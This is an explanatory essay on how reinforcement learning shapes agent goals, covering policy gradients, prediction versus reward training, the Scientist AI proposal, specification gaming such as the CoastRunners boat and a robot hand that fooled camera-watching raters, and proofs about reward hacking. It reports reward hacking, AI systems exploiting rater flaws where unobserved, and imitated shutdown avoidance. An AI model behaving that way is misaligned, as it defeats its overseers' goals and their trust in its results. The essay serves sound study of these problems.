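# What reinforcement learning agents pursue, and why reward alone does not settle it

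## How does an agent learn from reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment and receives a reward, a number that scores what it did. Much of machine learning uses examples labeled with the right answers, but a reinforcement learning agent has to find out for itself which actions score well. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents to play board games and video games, to choose which advertisement a web page displays, and more recently to refine the language models behind chatbots.

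Designers choose a reward with some purpose in mind, but the training method alone does not guarantee that the agent will acquire that purpose, or that it will aim to collect as much reward as it can. A very small example of what the reward does during training shows why.

### Pong as a learning problem

Pong, a table-tennis video game from 1972, is a common teaching example, used in NumPy's *Tutorial Policy Gradients Deep RL with Pong from Scratch*. Two players move rackets up and down, scoring when the ball gets past the other's racket, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent is a program that controls one racket. At each time step, it receives an observation (the pixels on the screen) and picks an action (up or down). The game then gives it a reward: +1 if it has just won a point, −1 if it has just lost one, and 0 otherwise.

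A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Murphy's book-length survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats this as a case of partial observability. The simplest remedy is to give the agent the last few frames together.

The delay between actions and rewards is harder to deal with. A game to 21 contains at most 41 points, so almost every reward is zero, and the move that won a point may have come long before the ball crossed the line. Reinforcement learning therefore judges an action by its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

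G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy sets it to 0.99 in his short Pong program. If the agent moves its racket and wins the point 50 steps later, the return for that move is about 0.61, and if it loses the point then, the return is about −0.61. Murphy points out that the designer chooses γ, like the reward function, and has to make it reflect the behaviour they want. If γ is 0, only the last action before a point gets any credit, whereas if γ is 1, a point counts the same whenever it comes, so winning the rally sooner doesn't increase the return.

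The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In Karpathy's program it is a neural network that takes in 6,400 pixel values (an 80 by 80 grid), passes them through 200 intermediate units and outputs a probability of moving up. Roughly 1.3 million adjustable numbers, the weights, determine that probability for each screen. The weights together are usually written as θ, and π_θ(a | o) is the probability that the policy picks action a on observation o. The agent learns by changing θ.

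### The policy-gradient update

Suppose for the moment that the game lasts one step: the agent picks an action a, a reward R(a) follows, and the game is over. The expected reward is the reward for each action weighted by how often the policy picks it:

J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) R(a)

To raise J, one needs its gradient, the list of slopes that gives the change in J for a small change in each weight. The rewards do not depend on θ, so

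∇J(θ) = Σ_a R(a) ∇π_θ(a)

This sum runs over every action, including actions that the agent did not take and whose rewards are unknown. A piece of algebra gets round the problem. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, one can write ∇π as π ∇ log π, which gives

∇J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) · R(a) ∇ log π_θ(a)

Each term now carries the probability of its own action, so the whole sum is an average over the actions the agent takes when it plays. One play supplies one sample of that average. After taking action a and collecting reward R, the training program therefore changes the weights like this:

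θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π_θ(a)

The factor ∇ log π_θ(a) is the direction in weight space that makes action a more likely. The learning rate α sets the general step size. R scales each step, and a negative R reverses it.

In a game with many steps, the program makes one such change for every action, using the return G_t in place of R. Moving the racket also changes which screens come up later, but the policy gradient theorem shows that the formula needs no extra term for this effect. The resulting algorithm is called REINFORCE.

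Now the numbers. Let the policy hold just two weights, h_A for "up" and h_B for "down", both starting at 0, and let it turn them into probabilities by the usual softmax rule:

π(A) = e^{h_A} / (e^{h_A} + e^{h_B})

When the weights h_A and h_B are both 0, each action has probability 0.5. The agent happens to pick A and receives a reward of 1. The slope of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) = 0.5 with respect to h_A, and −π(B) = −0.5 with respect to h_B. With a learning rate of 1, h_A becomes 0.5 and h_B becomes −0.5. The probability of A rises to e^{0.5} / (e^{0.5} + e^{−0.5}), or about 0.73.

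A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.88, a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5. If the agent picks A a second time and gets another reward of 1, the probability rises to 0.82, and a third time raises it to 0.87. Real training is much more gradual. Karpathy's program uses a learning rate of 0.0001 and plays ten whole games before each update to the weights, so that one lucky rally has little effect.

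Murphy notes that, for many common kinds of policy, these methods provably converge to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change to the weights would improve. That policy can be much worse than the best one. The estimates also vary a great deal from one sample to the next, which makes learning slow.

### The critic, and the need to explore

Part of that noise comes from giving credit too broadly. When the agent wins a rally, plain REINFORCE makes every action in the rally more likely, including the blunders. Blunders turn up more often in lost rallies, so the errors in credit average out, but only over thousands of rallies.

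Most current systems therefore train a critic alongside the policy to predict the return to expect from a given observation. The critic compares its prediction for one observation with the reward that came next plus its discounted prediction for the following observation, and moves the earlier prediction toward that sum. The training program then subtracts the critic's prediction from the return and scales the policy update by the difference. An action that leads to a return of 0.4 when the critic predicted 0.6 becomes less likely, even though its return was positive.

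In the two-action example, suppose A gives a reward of 1, B gives 0, and the critic correctly predicts the average reward of 0.5. Picking A then gives a multiplier of 0.5, and picking B gives a multiplier of −0.5. Either choice raises A's probability to 0.62. Without the critic, picking B would have left the probabilities unchanged because its reward is 0.

A critic does not help with actions the agent never tries. After three rewarded choices of A, the agent in the example picks B only about one time in eight. If B would have given a reward of 10, the agent may take a while to discover it, and each further reward for A makes B less likely to be chosen. Reinforcement learning therefore needs exploration, which is deliberate variety in the agent's choices. A policy that outputs probabilities explores to some extent anyway, and *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement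 Learning* (2024) describes adding noise to the policy as a common approach. Another method in Murphy's survey is to take the apparently best action most of the time and a random one with a small fixed probability. With two actions and a probability of 0.1, the agent then picks the less favoured action 5% of the time.

Exploration affects an agent's goals as well as its skill. However large the reward or penalty for a behaviour, it has no effect on the network's weights until the agent tries that behaviour or one the network treats as similar.

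### Where the reward goes

In the worked step, the reward of 1 appeared only as a multiplier on the change to the weights. The network took in an observation, but not the reward, and put out two probabilities. A separate training program then read the reward and adjusted the network's weights.

Designers can feed the latest reward to the network along with the next frame. They can also leave the on-screen score in the picture, since the score closely tracks past rewards. Without some such input, a reward affects the network only by changing its weights, so switching the reward off after training does not change how the agent plays.

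Ordinary descriptions blur the difference between the network and the training program that uses reward to update it. Murphy states the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, and his diagram of the agent places the reward calculation inside it. "Agent" here means the whole learning system, including the training program, and his statement defines the problem that system is meant to solve, not what the finished network does. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* objects to the phrase "get reward" on similar grounds, and *Reward is not the optimization target* uses the same mechanism to argue that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake.

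Each update depends on the reward function only through the rewards the agent receives in training. If two reward functions give the same rewards on every Pong screen the agent meets, but very different rewards on screens it never meets, then training with either one, given the same random draws, produces the same updates and the same final network.

Agents that plan use reward differently, by predicting it each time they choose an action. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of PlaNet, which learns one model of how its environment changes and another of how much reward each state brings. It then generates many possible action sequences and favours those with the highest predicted total reward. A policy-gradient network could in principle come to do something like this internally, but the training update does not require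 it.

### Reward, intended goal and pursued goal

Ordinary speech uses "the agent's goal" for three things, and in Pong it is easy to tell them apart.

The reward signal is the stream of +1s, −1s and 0s. The intended goal is what the designers want, such as an agent that plays table tennis well against anyone. The pursued goal is whatever aim best explains the trained agent's behaviour in both familiar and new situations. Here, saying that an agent pursues something means that its actions reliably tend to bring that thing about, even when circumstances change. It does not imply that the agent has feelings, desires or awareness. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the policy to choose its behaviour by predicting which outcomes will follow.

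The reward can differ from the intended goal because designers write it imperfectly. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match the designers' actual preferences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this frequently happens because people reward both what they want for its own sake and what they believe will lead to it. For example, a Pong designer might add a bonus for touching the ball, which is a means to winning.

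It is also unclear whether a perfect reward function always exists. Much of the field works from the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) accept it as a useful organising idea but argue that researchers should be clearer about its limits. They draw on Bowling and colleagues (2023), who showed that a standard reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action, can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences meet five conditions. One is that the designer can compare any two outcomes. Others rule out certain attitudes to risk.

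Even in Pong, rewarding each point can miss a designer's preference for low risk. Suppose one agent wins every game 21–15, and another wins half its games 21–0 and loses the other half 12–21. Ignoring the discount, both average a margin of six points, so they earn the same average reward, but a designer who wants a dependable winner would prefer the first. A reward of +1 per game won would separate the two agents but make feedback even rarer. But Abel and colleagues also cite a proof that no reward of the standard kind can express risk-sensitive goals in general.

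The gap between the reward signal and the goal the agent pursues is different, because even a flawless reward function does not close it. Suppose the agent trained against a single computer opponent that always left the bottom corner open. The agent learned to send the ball there, and it wins nearly every point. We could describe it as pursuing points or as pursuing shots into the bottom corner. Both descriptions fit everything it did in training, and both kinds of agent would have received the same rewards and updates.

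An agent that pursues points and one that pursues the bottom corner can behave differently under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later, such as a new opponent or a faster ball. If a new opponent guards the bottom corner, the agent that pursues points will start to aim elsewhere, provided it has the skill, while the agent that pursues the corner will keep hitting the ball straight at the opponent's racket. To identify which goal an agent has, one would have to look at where it aims and not just whether it loses, since unfamiliar screens can also make an agent play badly.

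## How does training on reward differ from training on prediction?

The Pong agent learned from the results of its own moves, whereas a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, first learns from text that people have already written. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers call this stage pretraining and run it on books, news articles, computer code and forum threads.

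A predictor's score depends on the probability it gave to existing text, while an agent's score depends on the results of its own actions. Even so, the formula for updating the weights is almost the same for both.

### One formula, two sources of samples

Write x for the text so far and y for the next token. Pretraining minimises a quantity called the log loss:

L(θ) = −(average of log π_θ(y | x) over the tokens in the training text)

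Training on prediction minimises a loss that depends on the probability the model gave the true next token. For each token, the loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and zero at 1. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected reward J(θ), averaged here over tokens that the model itself picks.

The two objectives lead to these updates:

- Prediction: θ ← θ + α · ∇ log π_θ(y | x), with y taken from the training text
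- Reward: θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π_θ(y | x), with y picked by the model

When the multiplier R is 1, the formulas for the two kinds of training match. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes training on example answers as a special case of the policy gradient, with a fixed dataset and R always equal to 1.

Suppose the policy's two weights, h_A and h_B, now set the probabilities of the words "won" and "lost" at the end of a sentence, each starting at 0.5. If the training text has "won", the prediction update raises that word's probability to 0.73, exactly as a reward of 1 did for action A.

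Over many updates the results diverge. Call the probability of "won" p, and suppose that 70% of the documents end the sentence with "won". Each "won" in the text raises h_A by α(1 − p), and each "lost" lowers it by αp, so the average change is

α(0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p) = α(0.7 − p)

The average change reaches zero when p is 0.7, so the predictor settles on the same proportions as its text.

Suppose the model now writes the last word itself and gets a reward of 1 whichever word it picks. It picks "won" with probability p, so the average change is α(p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p). This is zero for every p because the model samples each word at its current probability and both words get the same reward. If "won" gets 1 and "lost" gets 0.9, the average change becomes 0.1 · αp(1 − p). This is positive as long as the model uses both words, so the probability of "won" keeps rising toward 1 even though "lost"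 is nearly as good.

One can also describe reinforcement learning as a kind of prediction. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* for rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their training program samples several of the model's answers to each question, gives the wrong ones no weight, and trains the model to predict the correct ones. Each correct answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the pass rate, so if two answers out of eight are correct, each of the two counts four times.

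That target moves as the model changes, and it disappears once every answer is correct. From then on the average update is zero, whichever correct answers the model gives. If none of the eight answers is correct, there is no update either, so the model needs to explore here too.

### Consequences and credit

During pretraining, the model's predictions never become part of the text. Even if it predicts the tenth word badly, it predicts the eleventh from the real tenth word. Training therefore cannot favour an early prediction for making a later one easier.

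In reinforcement learning, the model writes the whole answer. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a game in which the question and the tokens written so far are the observation, the next token is the action, and the complete answer is a full game. One grade for the answer scales the update for every token in it, so a mistaken step in a correct solution also gets credit.

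Suppose human raters give slightly higher marks to answers that open with a compliment. Prediction training would make compliments about as common as they are in similar text. Training on the marks would make compliments steadily more common, because it reinforces all the words in a highly marked answer, including the opening ones. This can happen even if nobody has written an example of the tactic or noticed that it works.

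### What each kind of training favours

Board games give the clearest evidence that reward can produce strategies without anyone to copy. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go through reinforcement learning, without any human games. A predictor trained on weak players' games would learn to continue them with weak moves.

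Predicting text also involves goals, because many writers and many of their characters want something. Marks and his co-authors at Anthropic gave a base model, one that has had only pretraining, the opening of a story. In it, Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference without knowing that he is after the same job. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like that well, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

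*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the writer janus, argues that we should distinguish a language model from the characters it produces. On this view, the model resembles the laws of physics, which govern agents and rocks alike without sharing any agent's aims. The same network can continue a story for both a villain and the detective chasing him, then stop simulating both when the scene ends. janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds more generally that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective.

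The essay also considers whether the network might be an agent whose goal is to predict text correctly. Such an agent would have reasons to make text more predictable, to improve itself and to avoid being shut down. janus replies that pretraining never samples the model's output or evaluates its consequences, so it gives no reason to expect the model to have preferences about those consequences. This argument is strong as an account of what training rewards but weaker as an account of what a particular network has learned, so janus limits the claim to networks that have actually adopted the prediction objective.

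A model trained on prediction can also exceed the abilities of the people it learned from. As an example, janus cites the Decision Transformer, a sequence predictor. After training on random behaviour, it matched the best methods of its kind on some control tasks. When prompted for a high-scoring run, it combined pieces of many poor ones.

### The case for building predictors

If selection by consequences produces unwanted goals, one response is to build powerful systems that only predict. The fullest version of this proposal is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents as an alternative to general-purpose agents.

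They argue that a system poses the risk of escaping human control only if it has intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. In their view, a classifier trained on log loss has no such preference, but it would have one if its training artificially counted errors on one class double. They say that a language model trained only on human text also lacks such a preference, and that later training on instructions and human feedback usually gives it goals.

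Scientist AI would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model would propose theories to explain the data and give more weight to those that fit well and can be stated briefly. The inference machine would answer questions by averaging over the weighted theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory that needs ten more bits to include a hidden agenda starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the same theory without one. The inference machine would keep no memory between questions, and each well-posed question has a single correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. Bengio and his colleagues want to use the system for research and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

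The same paper's section on the dangers of imitating humans gives reasons not to treat any text predictor as safe. A prompt can lead a model to imitate a particular kind of person, including one who lies or who would go to great lengths to avoid being shut down. Instructing the model to make only true statements doesn't solve this, because people given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, and a good predictor will do the same. The model could also pursue an imitated person's goals with more than human ability, because it has learned from far more text than any person could read and can run as many fast copies.

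This is consistent with the claim that the network has no goal of its own, since a network can lack a constant aim and still write, on a given prompt, what a person with a bad aim would write. But it limits the claim's practical value. If someone connects the model to a program that carries out each suggestion and feeds back the result, the combination acts as an agent, whatever the training objective was. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way.

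The Scientist AI proposal addresses the problem of imitation by training the system to explain text instead of continuing it. When the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system records that someone wrote it and treats its truth as a separate, unobserved fact to estimate. Ordinary pretrained models have no such separation built in, so the safety case for Scientist AI doesn't transfer to them.

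#### Predictions that change what they predict

Even an honest forecast can affect the outcome. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails in 10% of such cases. If it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails in 99% of cases. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

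The 99% forecast, which ruins the bank, would even have a lower average log loss than the 10% forecast (about 0.06 against 0.33), because near-certain events are easier to predict. A training process that published forecasts and then reinforced those that scored well would therefore push toward the 99% forecast. Bengio and colleagues raise the general worry that a system maximising its long-run accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable.

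They reply that the training data should stay fixed, so that no published forecast is ever scored. They would also ask the system for probabilities in an imagined world where its answer has no influence. The bank question then has one answer, but that answer is about a world in which nobody reads the forecast. They also point out that the probability becomes undefined if the imagined world contradicts the data.

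Even when the data is fixed within one training run, *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* describes a slower feedback loop across successive models. Suppose a chatbot finds a good way to explain a formula, users pick it up, and it spreads into papers and blogs. The next model trains on those pages, which reinforces the computation behind the explanation if the new network has it. This can happen even if neither model has a goal.

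*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more formal version of the proposal. It requires that training never reward or select a predictor for the consequences of using it, which rules out choosing between saved versions of the model according to how their forecasts turned out. Where several forecasts would each make themselves true, a separate program picks one by written criteria. Someone still has to choose between the calm bank and the failed one, but people can now read the code that makes the choice. Observed consequences may enter the data for a later training run, labelled by source, so the slower feedback loop is only partly closed off.

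The 2026 paper also proves a bound:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar loss, measured over randomly initialised networks. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand. People are unlikely to dispute the inequality itself, but the safety case depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues support this by arguing that serious harm takes many coordinated errors and that training contains no signal favouring them.

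The bound does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or any agent that people build on top of the predictor. The step that sorts text into claims and facts so far has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The rule against rewarding consequences also rules out the training that developers use for today's chatbots.

### One model, several kinds of training

Current language models go through prediction and reward in turn. As *Select and Improve* (2026) describes the usual order, reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on example answers, and that training in turn started from a pretrained model. Song and colleagues add a stage called midtraining, which uses more carefully selected text. They show that one loss function can cover the whole sequence, with only the data and the weight on each token changing:

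| Stage | Source of the text | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text | 1 |
| Midtraining | Selected text | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to instructions | 1 in the answer, 0 in the instruction |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers | Set by the reward in the answer, 0 in the question |

Training is divided into stages for convenience. Song and colleagues trained a small model of 124 million weights on puzzles with checkable answers. They got higher accuracy by mixing selected text into late pretraining and throughout reinforcement learning than by running the stages one after another with the same amount of computing.

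Pretraining contributes most of the knowledge and the range of characters. A base model can already act as a rough version of a helpful assistant when its prompt includes a few sample conversations. Midtraining can add characters, and Anthropic has used it to train on stories and descriptions of AIs behaving admirably. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour in the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and more descriptions of bad behaviour made it behave worse.

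Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers to make the assistant role more consistent, and models can learn more from it than the examples show. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which developers fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models went on to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. Their explanation is that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips a flaw into a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes a flawed program on request may just be following instructions.

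Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the consequences of its outputs, and its effects depend on where the reward comes from. In training on human preferences, people compare or rate answers, and developers usually train a second network to predict those ratings and supply the reward. Ngo and colleagues stress that such a reward favours answers that appear harmless and ethical to the raters. Matching a rater's stated opinions can earn reward whether or not the opinions are right. For mathematics and programming, a program can instead check the final answer or run tests on the code, which removes the rater's taste but leaves the intermediate steps unjudged. In agent tasks, the model may search files, edit code and run commands many times before a single result determines the reward. These tasks spread credit for a result over the most steps and leave the most room for methods that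 nobody demonstrated.

A pretrained model also begins this stage with knowledge that the Pong agent, whose weights started out random, did not have. Its training text included descriptions of machine learning, human raters and their usual mistakes. Ngo and colleagues argue that a model able to apply such knowledge to its own situation could choose to exploit a flaw in the reward only where it predicts that nobody will notice.

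Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model. One view is that it mostly draws out abilities and characters the model already has. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, as some support for this view. As evidence against it, they cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small pretrained models seemed to learn chess skills from scratch. Marks and colleagues lean toward thinking that the goals in an AI assistant's behaviour come largely from the assistant character, because adapting a character is an easy way for training to fit the reward. They also describe how reward could create a goal that no character has. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though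 none of the characters has that goal.

Researchers have reported two informal tests of whether a trained model is still just a predictor. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. It treated the request as part of a data file and filled in the rest of the file, much as a base model would. In the second, a user promises to flip a coin and ask a question about dice if it lands heads, or request a program to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads with tails, while the base model usually gave about even odds.

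A neutral predictor should treat the coin as fair, so later training had changed the model's predictions even in the user's half of the conversation. A preference could be affecting the predictions, or the model could have learned to expect another harmless task after training on thousands of conversations about them. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter. They expect that much more training after pretraining will give goals outside any character more opportunity to form, although they saw no clear sign of this during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up that training.

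## How can a game score reward the wrong behaviour?

A misspecified reward function trains whatever behaviour it scores highly, including behaviour the designers don't want. Even the points in a boat-racing game can be a misspecified reward.

### CoastRunners and other cases

In the video game CoastRunners, players race motorboats around a course. Most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

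In 2016 the AI company OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after being knocked over. It steered in a large circle there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way.

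The learning algorithm had worked, since the reward was points and circling earned more of them than racing did. Anyone who saw only the benchmark scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

By 2020 a group at the AI company DeepMind had collected around 60 examples of what they call specification gaming. This is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

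In another case, people judged the behaviour themselves, watching through a camera as a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object. The hand learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it was grasping it.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to test a learning algorithm should be pleased by such results, because the agent has found an unexpected way to score. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used the same kind of search to find a famous move that surprised human experts. The researchers also warn that a better algorithm can make a slightly wrong reward function more of a problem, because a weak learner may never discover the loophole and may behave more as the designers intended.

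### Why designers reward progress

In Pong, even a bad player wins a point now and then. In many other tasks, an untrained agent never earns a reward by chance. For example, if an agent gets a reward only for riding a bicycle to a distant target, it falls over long before arriving when untrained, so every return is zero and the weights never change.

Reward shaping is the practice of adding smaller rewards for signs of progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and losing nothing on the rest. Marklund and colleagues write that the agent circled the goal, but in the original passage, which Klassen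 reproduces in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), it circled the starting point.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the pull of such a loop can be. Suppose reaching the finish pays 10 once and ends the game. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the finish, with no charge for stepping back. An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects 1 every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is

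1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50

An agent that starts ten steps from the finish and walks straight there collects ten bonuses and the final reward of 10, for a return of about 19. An agent that maximises return will therefore never finish.

The designer could shrink the bonus to 0.1 per step, which would make the loop worth only about 5, less than finishing. But if they then raise the discount factor to 0.999, to give distant rewards more weight, the loop is worth about 50 again. The designer has to retune the bonus after every such change.

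### A bonus that makes loops worthless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that needs no such tuning. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising that state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent gets the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose position X has potential 0 and its neighbour Y, one step nearer the finish, has potential 1. Moving from X to Y gives a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Moving back gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. The total discounted reward for the round trip is therefore zero.

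The same cancellation happens on any path. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the agent goes on for ever, the last term shrinks to zero. If the game ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the bonuses total −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

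An agent that walks from X through Y to the finish gets 0.99 for the first step. For the second it gets 10 + 0.99 × 0 − 1 = 9, which is 8.91 after discounting. The total is 9.9, the same as without the bonus, because the potential adds 0.99 at the first step and subtracts the same amount, after discounting, at the second.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing every change to a reward function that leaves the optimal policies the same.

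The best possible potential is the true value of each state, which is the return an optimal agent would get from there. With that potential, the reward for the next step alone would show whether an action was right. Nobody knows these values in advance, but estimates can help. In the 1999 experiments, potentials based on distance and subgoals substantially reduced learning time. The gain doesn't always carry over to harder problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal improvements in learning speed on a humanoid robot, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes of scale.

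Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward the designer started with. Krakovna and colleagues treat the CoastRunners targets as a badly chosen shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account the score itself came from hitting the targets. Adding potential-based shaping to that score would have left the boat with the same incentive to stay in the lagoon, so the designers needed to reward finishing the race.

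### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

Points in CoastRunners and metres towards a goal are both proxies, measures that usually go along with what the designers want. A measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates Goodhart's law with an office-cleaning robot. Under ordinary circumstances, a robot that uses more bleach has cleaned more. If designers reward bleach consumption, the robot may use more than it needs or pour it down the drain. Bleach use tracks cleaning among robots that are trying to clean, but training also searches through other behaviour and keeps whatever scores best.

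This also explains why early results can mislead. In some published experiments, the reward that designers intended rose with the proxy reward for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes such results in its survey of earlier work. It also cites Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately built proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

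Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when optimising a proxy is safe. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such switch exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

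"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two rooms, cleaning only the attic gets a proxy return of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gets 0. This proxy is hackable because the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, because no choice of rooms with a higher proxy return is worse for the owner.

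The proxy is no longer safe when the robot can randomize its actions. For example, one policy might always clean the attic and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy counts only the attic, so the first policy has the higher proxy return, 1 against 0.9. The owner values both rooms equally, and gets 1 from the first policy and 1.9 from the second.

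Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or at least one is trivial, giving all policies the same return. This is because a policy's expected return is a sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them, after discounting. If two nontrivial reward functions rank policies differently, then from almost any policy, a small shift in visits can raise one return and lower the other.

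The theorem also covers sets that contain only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones. It doesn't cover finite sets, for which the paper proves that a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

This result shows that a bad switch exists, but not whether training will make it or how much harm it would cause. In the cleaning example, the loss comes from giving up a kitchen that the robot had no incentive to clean anyway. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it also takes into account good behaviour that nobody would expect to find by optimising the proxy. For example, a dishwashing reward would rank solving climate change too low, but that doesn't much matter because a dishwashing agent won't solve climate change by accident.

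The theorem means that a designer can't write a reward for a narrow task and prove, from the reward function alone, that earning more of it will never conflict with people's wider values. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the policies an agent can adopt, limit the optimisation, or use a method that doesn't optimise a reward. They noted in 2022 that people had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, but that judgement looks less sound now that language models have learned to cheat on tests.

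### Means that turn into ends

Marklund and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, asked how large the error of rewarding a means as if it were an end has to be before it does serious harm. They answered with an environment of three states:

- a common state, with reward 0
- an instrumental goal, with reward −1, which the agent has to pass through
- a terminal goal, with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state

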